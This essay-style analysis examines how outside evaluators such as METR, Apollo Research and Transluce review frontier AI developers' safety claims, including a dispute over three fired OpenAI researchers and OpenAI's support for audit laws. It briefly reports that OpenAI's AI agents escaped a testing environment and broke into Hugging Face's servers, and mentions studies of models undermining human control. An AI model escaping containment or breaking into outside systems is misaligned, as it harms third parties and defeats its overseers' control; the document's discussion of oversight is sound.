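METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. This gives readers less reason to suspect the worst about the redactions.

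Developers evidently see some value in citing an outside evaluator. In the system card (the technical document accompanying a model) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research. But a developer chooses which outside findings to quote, and testing a model isn't the same as reviewing the developer's argument about it.

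Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report apparently had no outside review of the kind that its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request, since *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the Trust hadn't requested one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, still thought somewhat better of the company after reading the report, because it revealed alarming things that Anthropic didn't have to disclose and Mowshowitz had expected problems at least as bad. As in the earlier example of outside news, a developer can gain by showing a poor result if its audience feared a worse one.

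Mowshowitz's more favorable opinion depended on the assumption that Anthropic wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". An outside reviewer could have tested part of that assumption, but one who saw only the full report might still have missed something Anthropic never wrote down.

### OpenAI's safety cases and its assessors

In September OpenAI doubted that safety cases for AI could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had adopted safety cases by 18 November and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. An internal review can stop a bad release, but on its own it gives a sceptical outsider no evidence beyond the company's word.

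The four outside organisations that OpenAI announced two days earlier could offer more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

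Apollo's agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can learn which areas it couldn't examine and ask why. Otherwise, they might assume that a clean report covered everything.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors but said the pilot didn't meet Altman's commitment. By Rappoport's reasoning, a developer that promises full access but grants only part of it may get less credit than one that promised only that part.

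In an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations had set out what would make an outside review credible to them. They said an evaluator should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on its findings. The general veto that Anthropic held in the spring would be hard to reconcile with full editorial control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. This would suit a safety case well, because the developer would have to say in advance what would count against the case.

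### A dispute over talking to METR

Reviewers also learn from a company's employees, which can bring them into conflict with its secrecy rules. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, which host a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

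By early October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no further details.

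The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, and responded that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with other companies. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the firings had made staff less willing to disagree openly.

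Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. If OpenAI is right, the case illustrates a burden that outside review puts on developers, who have to give evaluators access without losing control of their secrets. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for supplying the evidence that makes a review useful.

Under either account, other employees may now be more cautious with reviewers, which would make a clean review less convincing. Suppose one in five models has a serious problem that staff know about. If staff speak freely and a reviewer hears of the problem 60% of the time, a model with a clean review still has a 9% chance of having one. If caution cuts the 60% to 30%, that chance rises to 15%. A regulator that needs to be 90% sure there is no serious problem would accept the first review and reject the second, even if the developer had nothing to hide. OpenAI's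 published protocols for its November pilot include a section on discussions with employees, so the company seems to recognise that assessors need them.

### Why a developer might ask for compulsory checks

Some developers now support laws that would require outside checks. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced the company's support for two California bills. SB 813 would set up a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would create rules for AI auditors. Lehane also noted OpenAI's earlier support for the Illinois law that requires yearly audits, and called for mandatory national safety rules.

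Lehane argues that people and governments won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it. If that's right, a developer could gain from proof of its safety claims even when no regulator has to approve its models. This gives some support to the idea that OpenAI expects compulsory checks to be profitable. But it is equally a reason to buy outside reviews voluntarily, as OpenAI has begun to do, so it doesn't explain why the company would want a law.

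One explanation is that a law also binds competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a later proposal in which OpenAI argued that a company that slows down alone can lose ground to its rivals. A developer might support a rule that lowers its payoff if being the only one bound by the rule, or losing a race, would be worse.

OpenAI may also want to influence rules it expects anyway. Lehane would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, with consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised rules and for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. One set of rules would probably cost less to follow than several, and security standards for assessors would protect the company's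 secrets.

Or the company may mean what it says about the danger. Lehane writes that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills and changed its mind after a recent jump in AI capabilities. The endorsement also came two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, when it had an obvious reason to show that it took safety seriously.

OpenAI also risked little by endorsing the two California bills, since both had already passed the legislature and its support could at most influence the governor's decision. SB 813, as Lehane describes it, sets up a process for approving assessors but doesn't require developers to hire one. OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits is somewhat better evidence that it can tolerate mandatory checks, but that doesn't mean it would gain from them.

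### Effects on sales, insurance and share prices

METR's reviews cover the quality of an argument. They don't measure whether Anthropic later sold more, got better treatment from an insurer or regulator, or was valued more highly by investors. The effects on Anthropic's standing described above are therefore inferences, unlike the lower interest rates that Minnis found for audited companies.

Measuring such effects would be hard with so few reviews. The March review appeared about a month after the report it assessed, while customers were still getting to know the model, so an increase in sales could easily have come from the model's abilities rather than the review. Researchers might learn more by asking large customers what they would pay, and insurers what terms they would offer, after reading the same safety report with or without METR's review. They could assign the versions at random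 and test whether readers notice the difference between the March and May verdicts or remember only that METR agreed with the conclusion both times.
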